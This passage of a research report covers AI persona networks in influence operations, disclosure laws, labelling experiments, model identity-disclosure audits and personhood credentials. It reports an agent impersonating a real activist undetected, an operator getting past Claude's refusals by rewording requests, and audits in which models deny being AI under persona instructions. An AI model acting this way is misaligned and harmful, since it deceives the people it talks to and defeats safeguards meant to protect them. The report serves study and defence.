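Because the agency is French, Article 50 is more likely than any American bot law to affect it. From 2 August 2026, the agency would have to label AI-written articles about a war unless a human had reviewed them and somebody held editorial responsibility. Many of the commenting accounts used AI-generated portraits, but any portraits made in 2025 would apparently fall under the European Commission's exemption for older deepfakes.

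Anthropic links an Istanbul technology company to about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. The company's software let users set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister. The software reported millions of views for one official, a figure Anthropic could not verify.

A smaller operation came closer to a persistent AI agent. Anthropic links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its members shared an agent with long-term memory files, which could keep producing material without a person directing each session. The agent also imitated a real activist on Telegram, after reading about 8,400 of his posts, and held political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. A committee still reviewed and approved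 material, so the agent could not choose its own political positions.

The longest-running documented personas are seven invented journalists whom OpenAI traced to Iran. They published nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. People ran the campaign, using ChatGPT to polish the articles and write to editors. It looked to OpenAI like the work of a hired company.

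One of the seven claimed to be an American freelance writer. Instagram's public information about his account placed it in Iran, and X's showed a connection through an app for West Asia, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A bot label would not have revealed this apparent link to Iran. Bot disclosure laws might not have required one anyway, because a person who submits an AI-polished article under a false name is not obviously running a bot.

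### The swarm forecast and the simulation

In January 2026 the journal Science published a paper by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues on malicious AI swarms. Menczer, a member of the team, says they believe current technology already lets organisations deploy large numbers of coordinated agents on several platforms, where the agents would adapt to the people they meet. In this forecast, a swarm might, for instance, make opposition to a candidate look widespread and bipartisan, and many apparently independent voices would keep repeating the message even if fact-checkers disproved individual claims.

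Menczer's group simulated a social network in which hidden accounts tried different tactics to influence a target community, and infiltration worked best. Menczer expects real swarms to follow infiltration by faking agreement, since people tend to believe what everyone around them seems to believe. The simulation can suggest how messages might spread, but it cannot confirm that false agreement would change a real person's vote, because its users follow rules the researchers chose.

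Parts of the forecast have already come true. In the 2025 network, Claude chose how each persona should respond to other people's posts, and the exiles' agent had lasting memory and worked without constant direction. On the four-level scale by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, both systems seem to fall between the second level, where people largely direct the personas, and the third, where the personas are more autonomous. Neither system set its own political goals, and the two developer reports don't show that many people came to trust the personas.

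### How many people the networks reach

Sceptics can point to the developers' own ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI use the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. A Category One campaign stays within one community on one platform. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a Category Two campaign reaches several communities on one platform or one community on several, and a Category Six campaign provokes a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence. None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in 2024 scored above two. One of them, run by the Israeli firm Stoic, had 510 Facebook accounts, but fewer than 100 accounts had joined its Facebook group.

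The ratings from 2026 show a similar weakness in networks of fake accounts.

| Operation | Main way of reaching people | Category | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | Fake news sites and X accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
| Istanbul technology company | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | 2 | Anthropic |
| Iranian exile group | Its own media and supporting accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
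| Iranian fake journalists' comments | Social media | 2 | OpenAI |
| Iranian fake journalists' articles | Real online outlets | 4 | OpenAI |
| Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | A local FM station and Telegram | 4 | Anthropic |
| Russian fake think tank in Latin America | Local staff, events and news coverage | 5 | OpenAI |

The operations that spread furthest relied on existing audiences, a conclusion OpenAI also drew when it compared the campaigns in its October report, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Russian operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report on one such event drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. A bot disclosure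 law would have done almost nothing about this operation, because the operators used AI for only a minority of the work and their think tank employed real people who didn't know whom they were working for.

Another Russian campaign promoted a supposed research body, the International Burke Institute, through posts that often appeared to come from ordinary users. Most posts got few views, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt concludes that AI is speeding up such operations more than transforming them. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

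The sceptics are probably right about most networks that developers have caught. But Anthropic says it disrupted several before they could build an audience, so their low ratings on the Breakout Scale partly reflect early intervention. The scale also measures how far a message spreads, so a persona that spent a year winning the trust of 300 people in one running group would rate Category One even if all of them bought the shoes it recommended.

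An account's popularity may affect a post's reach more than whether AI wrote it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that posts from the same AI-written batch drew either tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending mainly on how popular the account was. That explains why new fake accounts usually fail. It also suggests that an established persona could do much better, since one that lasts for years has time to build a following.

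### What AI developers forbid

AI developers set their own rules for customers, and Anthropic's are broader than most of the laws. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to run fake personas that mislead people about who is behind a message, how many people share a view or whether they are dealing with a human. Its examples include sockpuppets, fake reviews and bots that claim to be human. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reported that a new section, due to take effect on 12 November, would cover both commercial and political deception, as well as building tools for it. The policy also bans selling such tools. It still allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

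The policy also requires any consumer-facing chatbot or agent that communicates directly with outside users to disclose that it is AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. It does not have to name its operator. Customers are responsible for what their agents do, and Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents to manage multiple accounts in order to evade detection. If the forty accounts ran on Claude, they would break these rules from the first day in variants A, B and C. Their followers could not enforce the policy, and the usual penalty would be losing access to Claude.

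OpenAI bans customers who run covert influence operations, which it defines as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or politics while hiding who is responsible or what they want. That definition could cover AI personas commenting on a ballot measure, but it does not naturally fit personas recommending running shoes.

Developers also try to train models to refuse such work. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. This rule is easiest to apply when Claude is talking to the person who asks. In a network of personas, the question may reach Claude as another post to answer in character. Claude rejected several requests from the Malaysian operation, including one for a document it had identified as political defamation, but the operator reworded them in milder terms and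 kept building.

Operators can switch to another developer's models when one bans them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 came from an actor OpenAI had already disrupted in 2024. OpenAI does not name the operation, but it was probably the one with a hundred personas. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators also use several companies' models at different stages of their work, so no single developer sees everything they do.

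None of these rules binds someone who runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anthropic's policy applies only to people who use its products and services. Someone who runs another developer's model on their own computer has no account for Anthropic to close and sends it no prompts to inspect. Some open-weight models come with licences that forbid deception, but the developers usually can't see who violates the terms. Users can also retrain these models to remove their safeguards, which Menczer expects competent bot operators to do.

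GoLaxy uses models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, according to SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign*. If GoLaxy runs them on its own machines, DeepSeek cannot see the prompts. The French agency used Claude, so Anthropic could examine its requests and cut it off. A company that ran the forty accounts on a downloaded model would avoid that risk, and the social network would be the only business able to notice the accounts.

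## Experiments on what disclosure changes

If neither the AI developer nor the social network notices an artificial persona, its followers have to recognise it themselves. In recent experiments, people who were trying to identify the AI in a text conversation often could not. Disclosure would solve that problem, but its effect on behaviour varies widely. It sharply reduced sales in one experiment and barely made political arguments less persuasive in others.

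### Whether people can tell

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used the format Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. The machine passes if judges do no better than guessing. In the five-minute version, 126 students and 158 online workers played 1,023 games. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 percent of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 percent. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23 percent, so they were not merely guessing.

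The two language models did this well only when Jones and Bergen gave them a persona, that of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When told little more than to convince the judge, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of its games and Llama 38 percent. The higher figures are the relevant ones because anyone who runs an account under an invented identity has already written a persona.

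Judges still did poorly when they had more time. In a 15-minute version with 205 new participants, GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games and Llama 56 percent. People who knew more about language models or used chatbots often were no better at spotting them. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the other party to ignore its instructions, which few people would do when chatting with a friendly stranger.

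Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to struggle in Finnish, which makes up much less of the training data than English. In May 2026 they had 36 judges question a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided. Many were wrong because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for memories, tastes and other signs of a personal life. With so few judges, the test could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

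The software in the Finnish test also told the model to write about as many words as the human had, which removed a useful clue. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where people and AI agents held group discussions, the agents' messages were more than three times as long as the humans', and people told the two apart with 72 percent accuracy. Judges in a test of spoken conversation, *Human or Machine?* (2026), reached 73 percent. People can therefore still detect some AI systems, but an operator can shorten a model's messages with one line of instructions, and text accounts have no voice for people to judge.

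All these participants knew they might be dealing with a machine. Someone scrolling through a feed gets no such warning and may never consider the possibility.

### Sales calls and cooperation games

The strongest evidence that disclosure changes behaviour comes from a field experiment on telephone sales by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), published as *Machines vs. Humans*. The experiment randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers were from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80 percent.

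Customers considered the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent as the undisclosed one. Disclosure had a smaller negative effect when it came late or when the customer had experience with AI. People have far more experience with AI now than in 2019, so the same label might hurt sales less. The timing result gives the company in the forty-account example a commercial reason to delay disclosure until the twelfth month. A duty to disclose at first contact would prevent that delay.

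In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit the other. The researchers told players, truthfully or falsely, whether their partner was a bot. Bots were better than humans at getting a partner to cooperate, but disclosure cancelled that advantage. Players' bias against bots persisted even after repeated experience of bots that cooperated.

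This is evidence against the idea that a labelled account could win people over by behaving well for long enough, though rounds of a game are a poor substitute for months of friendly conversation. It also shows that disclosure can disadvantage the people it protects. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* gives the example of a help desk, where bots might solve problems faster if callers mistook them for humans.

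### Political messages

Experiments on political persuasion have mostly found that an AI label makes little difference. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had. They told a third group nothing about the author. In that group, 39 percent thought a human had written the message, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

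The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so it probably removed less than a fifth of the effect. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Nearly 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. The word "expert" might explain it, because it could have offset a dislike of AI. The experiment took place in 2024, and attitudes may have changed since then.

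Experiments with conversations have had similar results. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Some participants were told to expect an AI and others "an expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups. However, 21 percent of those told to expect an expert suspected an AI.

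The newest of these experiments took place in late July 2026, days before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, which revealed that it was trying to persuade them and was supposed to hide this. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

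Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that regulators should require disclosure of a chatbot's purpose as well as the fact that it is an AI. That seems right for chatbots, but the experiment can't show how a label would affect an account that passes for human. In every group, 98 to 99 percent of participants realised that they were talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing from the label.

Other work supports the idea that motive matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economics when people believed it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation partly protected people from being persuaded.

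A few studies have found that the AI label itself weakens persuasion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. The review also cites work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this.

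### Why a label hurts some messages more than others

Participants in the persuasion experiments had agreed to read a message or hold a conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two exchanges. These experiments therefore mostly measured the effect of disclosure on people who stayed, while the sales experiment also captured customers who could hang up if they disliked talking to a chatbot. This difference could explain much of why disclosure caused an 80 percent loss in the sales experiment and almost none in the persuasion experiments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people outside an experiment might ignore a labelled campaign altogether.

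The experiments also measure different outcomes, which depend on trust to different degrees. Buying a financial product over the telephone requires some trust in the seller, and cooperating in a game requires trust that the other player will reciprocate. Being persuaded by a policy argument requires less trust, because a reader can judge the reasoning without knowing who wrote it. Boissin and colleagues think their chatbot succeeded because of the facts it presented, and a human could have presented the same facts.

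A label should reduce belief in a claim more when it removes evidence for that claim. A photograph is evidence that an event happened, unless AI made it. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The larger effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th. The labels reduced people's willingness to share the posts by less, between 0.11 and 0.15 standard deviations. For text, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults judged a labelled article less accurate, but that the label had limited other effects.

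Personal testimony is more like the photograph than the policy argument. If followers learned that an account was a bot, they could still check whether the running shoes weigh 240 grams, but they would have no reason to believe its claim that the shoes had cured its knee pain. Gallegos and colleagues also expect labels to matter more for personal or human-like appeals than for the factual messages they tested. Most of the comments from the University of Zurich's AI accounts on Reddit made such appeals. A label would therefore probably make an invented life story less persuasive, even though the experiments on political messages found no effect.

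### Side effects of labels

Labelling some accounts could make people trust unlabelled accounts too much. In earlier work on this "implied truth effect", described by Altay and Gilardi (2024) in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, fact-checking labels on some false headlines made people more likely to believe and share unlabelled false headlines. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain how the labelling works.

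The same paper describes a related experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. People trusted a profile less if they thought AI had written it, but only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. This shows that a label's effect depends on what surrounds it. None of these experiments measured whether an unlabelled bot becomes more credible when the accounts around it carry bot labels. The risk is plausible on Reddit, which labels bots but cannot find them all.

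Labels may also lose their effect as people get used to them, a risk that Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) raise about on-screen notices in *Disclosure By Design*. The disclosure experiments did not measure this, because they showed people a label only once or for one conversation. A small label beside every post for a year would be a harder test of attention. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost 98 percent of the people who saw only the AI label remembered it correctly afterwards, but nearly 30 percent of the group without a label also remembered seeing one.

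A third side effect is excessive distrust. Altay and Gilardi found that readers doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by a human, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. A person who used a chatbot to fix their grammar could lose credibility in the same way if a platform's label did not distinguish editing from authorship.

### Whether models admit what they are

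If a follower asks whether an account is a bot, the European Commission expects systems covered by Article 50 to answer truthfully. Several researchers have tested whether models do. They usually give a model a persona in the system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts, and then ask the model whether it is an AI.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, put five such questions to each of three models, 20 times each. None of the models ever disclosed that it was an AI. Gausen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models with 20 questions and a range of instructions. With an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt, most of the models nearly always disclosed. A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, lowered the disclosure rate below 50% for most of them.

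The institute's larger audit, *RealityTest* (2026), tested 17 text models with questions from people in 49 countries. The models had a role to play but no instruction about whether to disclose, and their disclosure rates ranged from 8 to 92 percent. All the Google models had rates among the lowest.

| Audit | Models | Instructions | Admitted being AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, December 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 | Keep up a human persona | 0% |
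| Gausen and colleagues, March 2026 | Six text models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 | Human persona, never say you are AI | Under 1.5% |
| *RealityTest*, June 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | A role only | 92% |
| | GPT-5.1 | A role only | 86% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | A role only | 66% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | A role only | 52% |
| | GPT-4o | A role only | 13% |
| | The best text and speech models | Never say you are AI | 3–27% |

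The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 suggests that developers can train models to be much more honest about being AI. But a model that discloses this while playing a role may not do so when instructed to hide it. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed almost 90 percent of the time without a role, but less than 5 percent of the time when given a one-sentence instruction not to. When Gausen and colleagues added an instruction always to disclose when asked, the models still did so less than a quarter of the time if the operator had also forbidden it. These audits do not cover the models released in the autumn of 2026, which may behave differently.

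The rates also depend on what researchers count as an admission. *RealityTest* counts only an explicit statement, while *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) also counts a denial of human experience, such as a remark about having no personal experiences.

In *RealityTest*, differences in how people phrased the question explained 26 percent of the variation among text models' answers, while differences between the models explained 18 percent. *RealityTest* also described an ambiguous conversation to people and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31 percent of the replies asked directly. Direct questions were rarest in scenarios involving deception, and in dating scenarios people probably feared offending a real match. A follower of the invented runner might hesitate for the same reason.

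In variant A, the company ordered human personas and could easily add an order never to admit to being an AI. In variants B and C, no human gave such an order, so whether the agent admitted to being an AI would depend more on the model, unless the agent had written the order into its own instructions.

### Months of contact

The longest conversations in these recognition tests lasted 100 minutes. An account that posts for a year has many more opportunities to contradict itself, such as by forgetting which knee it injured, but readers would have to notice. In the Finnish test, judges based only 5 percent of their assessments on consistency with earlier answers, and doing so did not make them more accurate. Jones and Bergen think tests lasting an hour or several hours would better show how well models could sustain a long deception, but even those would be much shorter than eleven months of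 posts about running and cooking.

It is also unclear how people react when they learn that an account they already like is run by AI. The sales experiment suggests that late disclosure does less harm to the seller, perhaps because the customer has already formed a good impression. Members of r/changemyview were angry when they learned about the Zurich accounts, and a follower who had confided in a persona for months might be even angrier. Kalla's eight-week experiment on covert persuasion did not test disclosure.

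A label might have its largest effect before any relationship begins. The persuasion experiments supplied an audience, but a social media account has to attract one. People may not follow an account with a runner persona if it is labeled as a bot. Researchers could test this by running AI accounts in a consenting community, labeling half of them from the first day and the rest only in the final month. They could then compare how many followers each group gained, how many stayed after the late labels appeared, and how many took the accounts' advice.

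## Credentials for people and identifiers for agents

A bot label works only if the operator applies it or the platform catches operators who don't. Two other proposals rely less on the operator's honesty. Personhood credentials would limit how many accounts one person can open, whether a human or a machine writes the posts, which would make the forty accounts in the running example harder to open. Agent identifiers would link an AI agent to a person or company responsible for it, which would help mainly with agents whose operators are willing to be identified.

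### How a personhood credential works

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) assume that AI cannot appear in person or break modern cryptography. The second assumption holds only while the particular algorithms in use remain unbroken, so issuers would have to be ready to replace them.

The issuer could be a government, a nonprofit or a company. It checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials, using one or more of these methods:

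- Identity documents, such as passports or tax numbers, which governments already try to limit to one per person.
- Biometrics, such as an iris scan or fingerprint, which the issuer compares with those of earlier applicants. Nearly everyone has these, but the data are sensitive.
- A web of trust, in which people who already hold credentials vouch for new applicants. Someone with several separate groups of friends might obtain several credentials.

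*Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later design study with almost the same title, mentions the Idena blockchain, which instead requires members to pass a Turing test. Such a test is a poor way to verify personhood now that language models can pass for human in conversation.

Once the issuer is satisfied, the system could work in three steps:

1. The applicant's device creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys.
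2. When the person opens an account on a website, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Here the statement is that the person holds a private key matching some public key on the list. The site doesn't learn which one.
3. The device also sends a number called a nullifier, so that the site can tell whether somebody has already used the credential there.

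In simplified form, the nullifier is n = f(k, s), where k is the secret in the credential, s identifies the site and f is a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse. The same person always produces the same n on one site, so the site can count their accounts. They produce a different n on another site, so the two sites can't use n to tell that they share a user. The issuer doesn't learn where anyone uses a credential.

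Credentials would expire, or holders would have to prove themselves again periodically, which would make a stolen credential less useful. A lost phone is harder to handle, because an issuer that protects privacy by keeping no record of who holds which credential doesn't know which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry periods, so that the person soon needs a new credential anyway.

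A site could limit each credential to a small number of verified accounts, such as one or three. It could then promote those accounts or let readers filter out unverified ones. Someone who was banned could not return with the same credential. Unlike content labels, credentials would also work against bots that only repost what real people have written.

### Applying the cap to the forty accounts

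Suppose the social network requires a credential for every account, allows one account per credential and accepts one issuer. The company can't enrol because it isn't a person, so it needs forty people to get forty accounts. If the network accepts three issuers, each person can obtain three credentials, and the company needs only fourteen people. With ten issuers it needs four. Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that nobody has to depend on a single one, but each additional issuer raises the number of accounts one person can hold. With ten, the system would do little more than enforce the ten-account limit already in X's rules.

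The cap applies regardless of intent, so it would affect variants A and B equally. The hobbyist in variant C would have to stop at one, three or ten accounts unless other people helped.

Credentials don't stop an employee from verifying an account and then handing it to the agent, and China's identity checks have the same weakness. Adler and colleagues accept this, giving the example of someone who lets an AI run a romance scam from their one verified dating profile, but they argue that a single profile does less damage than many. That is true of spam, but a persistent persona gains influence by knowing its followers well, which takes only one account.

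Strangers might also rent out their accounts. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if one credential can open unlimited accounts, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent per CAPTCHA solved. Capping the accounts per credential makes each rental more expensive because each person has few to offer. If credentials expired every three months and the network required a new proof each time, forty accounts would need 160 proofs a year. At $50 per proof, the company would pay $8,000, which a marketing department could afford but most hobbyists could not. Dozens of people would also know about the arrangement, and any of them could tell a journalist.

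Someone who lends out their credential would risk losing access to the network if the network suspended the account. That would deter only people who want to use the network themselves. Buying a credential is riskier than borrowing one, because the issuer may later ask for the original holder's passport or iris scan.

Credentials could even help AI personas whose operators obtain them. If the invented runner has a "verified person" badge, followers may assume that a person writes her posts. Sites would still have to look for signs that a verified user has handed the account over to software, such as activity at all hours. Because the credential hides its holder's name, a follower who bought the shoes could not use it to find the company.

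### What an agent identifier contains

Agent identifiers are meant to help with that last problem. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a record for each instance of an AI system. In the simplest case, an instance is one user's session with the system. The record has a unique identifier and attributes that could include safety test results, earlier incidents, the instructions the system received, and any instances that it created or that created it.

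The links between instances matter most for persona networks. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to run an influence campaign, and the agent creates many others that each target one person. If every agent's record points back to the first agent, an investigator who finds one of them can find the rest. The same links would let a social network see that forty accounts posing as unrelated runners and cooks came from one agent, even before it knew who operated that agent.

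Some people would see just part of the record. A follower might see only that the account is an AI agent and who supplied it, while only the authorities could see the user's name.

Anyone relying on a record needs to know that nobody has altered it, that it comes from its supposed author, and that it belongs to the agent using it. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can largely establish the first two. For the third, the system has to bind the record to what the agent sends, so that an operator can't copy a respectable agent's record and use it for a different agent.

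Even a genuine record may contain false claims. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) consider claims by users, by the companies that run agents and by outside auditors. As a warning, they cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more need of a certificate.

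### Tracing an agent to a person

Chan and colleagues compare identifiers to car licence plates, which let the authorities find a driver whose name other drivers can't see. The comparison suggests how a victim might trace an agent:

1. The victim saves the agent's identifier along with the offending post.
2. The victim, or a court, takes it to a trusted intermediary that holds the operator's verified identity.
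3. The intermediary decides whether the request justifies disclosure, as an internet provider does when police ask about a customer.
4. It either names the operator or uses the information itself, for example by passing on a complaint.

Chan and colleagues leave open who could make such a request and on what grounds. Loose conditions would let people unmask their critics, but many victims would get no answer under strict ones.

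Scott Shambaugh could have used such a system against the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked him on its blog. But the agent ran on free software, and its operator could have left the identifier out. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favors cryptographic identifiers that an agent's owner can generate without a central provider. These can prove that two messages came from the same agent. But an operator could generate many identifiers as easily as one, so a trusted party would still have to confirm who was behind them.

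An AI agent's identifier has to lead to a human or a company. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose registration proposal is outlined on Marginal Revolution, observes that older nonhuman legal persons, including corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find and replace.

An agent could also carry its principal's personhood credential, which would show, without naming anyone, that a real person had delegated a task to it. A site could then recognise when several agents share a principal and suspend them together. Adler and colleagues predict that honest people would choose to verify their agents, so unverified agents would look suspicious. That suspicion might be useful in a marketplace where agents openly negotiate for their owners, but it wouldn't fall on the forty accounts, because they claim to be people and nobody expects them to carry an agent's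 credential.

The European Union's digital identity wallets, and a proposed version for businesses, could store attestations of an agent's identity, its attributes and what it has authority to do, according to a footnote in the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50. The shoe company's business wallet could confirm that an agent was negotiating on its behalf, but a company that wanted to hide its connection to forty personas would not present its wallet. The guidelines offer the wallets as one example of how to disclose an agent's identity, and call for verifiable proof only "to the extent feasible".

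### What is in use in 2026

World ID, developed by the company Tools for Humanity, is the largest system similar to a personhood credential. A device called an Orb scans users' irises. The number of people with a "Proof of Human" rose from about 13 million in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), to almost 18 million by March 2026. The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026) reports that the total was more than 18 million by October 2026, so growth seems to have slowed sharply.

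Some counts of World ID users are much higher because they include people who installed the app but never visited an Orb. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* reports that World counted 26.1 million ID holders in April 2025, of whom only 12.35 million had verified themselves. Use also varies by region. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.1 million users in North America, so an American network that required World ID would exclude almost all potential users.

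World's optional checks let Tinder users show that a real person is behind a profile and let people on a Zoom call confirm that they are not talking to a deepfake. In March 2026 World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets a person delegate their proof of being human to an AI agent. In October it began offering these tools to financial firms, but Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* notes that no bank was among the named partners and that some partners had links to World's investors.

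Reddit's checks on suspected bots are much weaker than a personhood credential. For now, an account can pass with Face ID or a passkey, a login key stored on a person's device (Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*). According to a report quoted on Slashdot, Reddit has considered World ID and may have to use government documents in places with age verification laws, such as Britain and Australia. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in a statement quoted by Help Net Security that the company prefers outside tools that do not reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or their Reddit activity to the tool's provider.

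A passkey suggests somebody with a device was present, but one employee could pass the check for all forty accounts. The company could also buy older accounts, which Novaknown lists as one way to plant a recommendation on Reddit. The table compares what different checks can establish.

| Check | Does it show that a person took part? | Does it limit accounts per person? | Can a victim find out who is responsible? |
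|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey or phone unlock | Usually, at that moment | No | No |
| Phone number | No | Weakly, because people can get more numbers | Sometimes, through the phone company |
| Government identity document | Usually, but AI can fake a photo of one | Yes, if the site keeps a record | Yes, through the site |
| Personhood credential | Yes, when the person enrolled | Yes, for each issuer | No |
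| Agent identifier tied to a person | No | Only if the site counts each person's agents | Yes, if whoever holds the name releases it |

Standards for agents are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update, the proposed project would study how to trace an agent's actions to the human who delegated them. It would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password.

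The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The interest is understandable, since businesses want to know which agents are using their systems. But Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token works only with a particular service, so it can't connect an agent's activity on one social network with its activity on another. It also gives followers no information about the account they are reading.

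### Objections and replies

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. A network that required one would shut these people out. Adler and colleagues reply that networks could make credentials optional, and that issuers using biometrics or a web of trust could reach people who lack government documents. But an optional credential would limit only the number of verified accounts, so the company could still run its forty personas unverified. Strict limits would therefore exclude some people, at least until almost everyone can get a credential.

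Surveillance is the main complaint against World. By mid-2025, Spain and Hong Kong had banned its operations, and regulators in Germany and Argentina had investigated them, according to Fortune. IAPP (2025) also lists investigations in Brazil, Kenya and South Korea, and reports that some regulators fined the project or demanded that it delete data. The company says that it stores no personal or biometric data and that verification information stays on the user's phone. That answers part of the complaint, but users can't easily check it, and they can't replace their irises if the company is wrong. Cryptography that keeps a website from learning who someone is can't prove that the scanner discarded their image.

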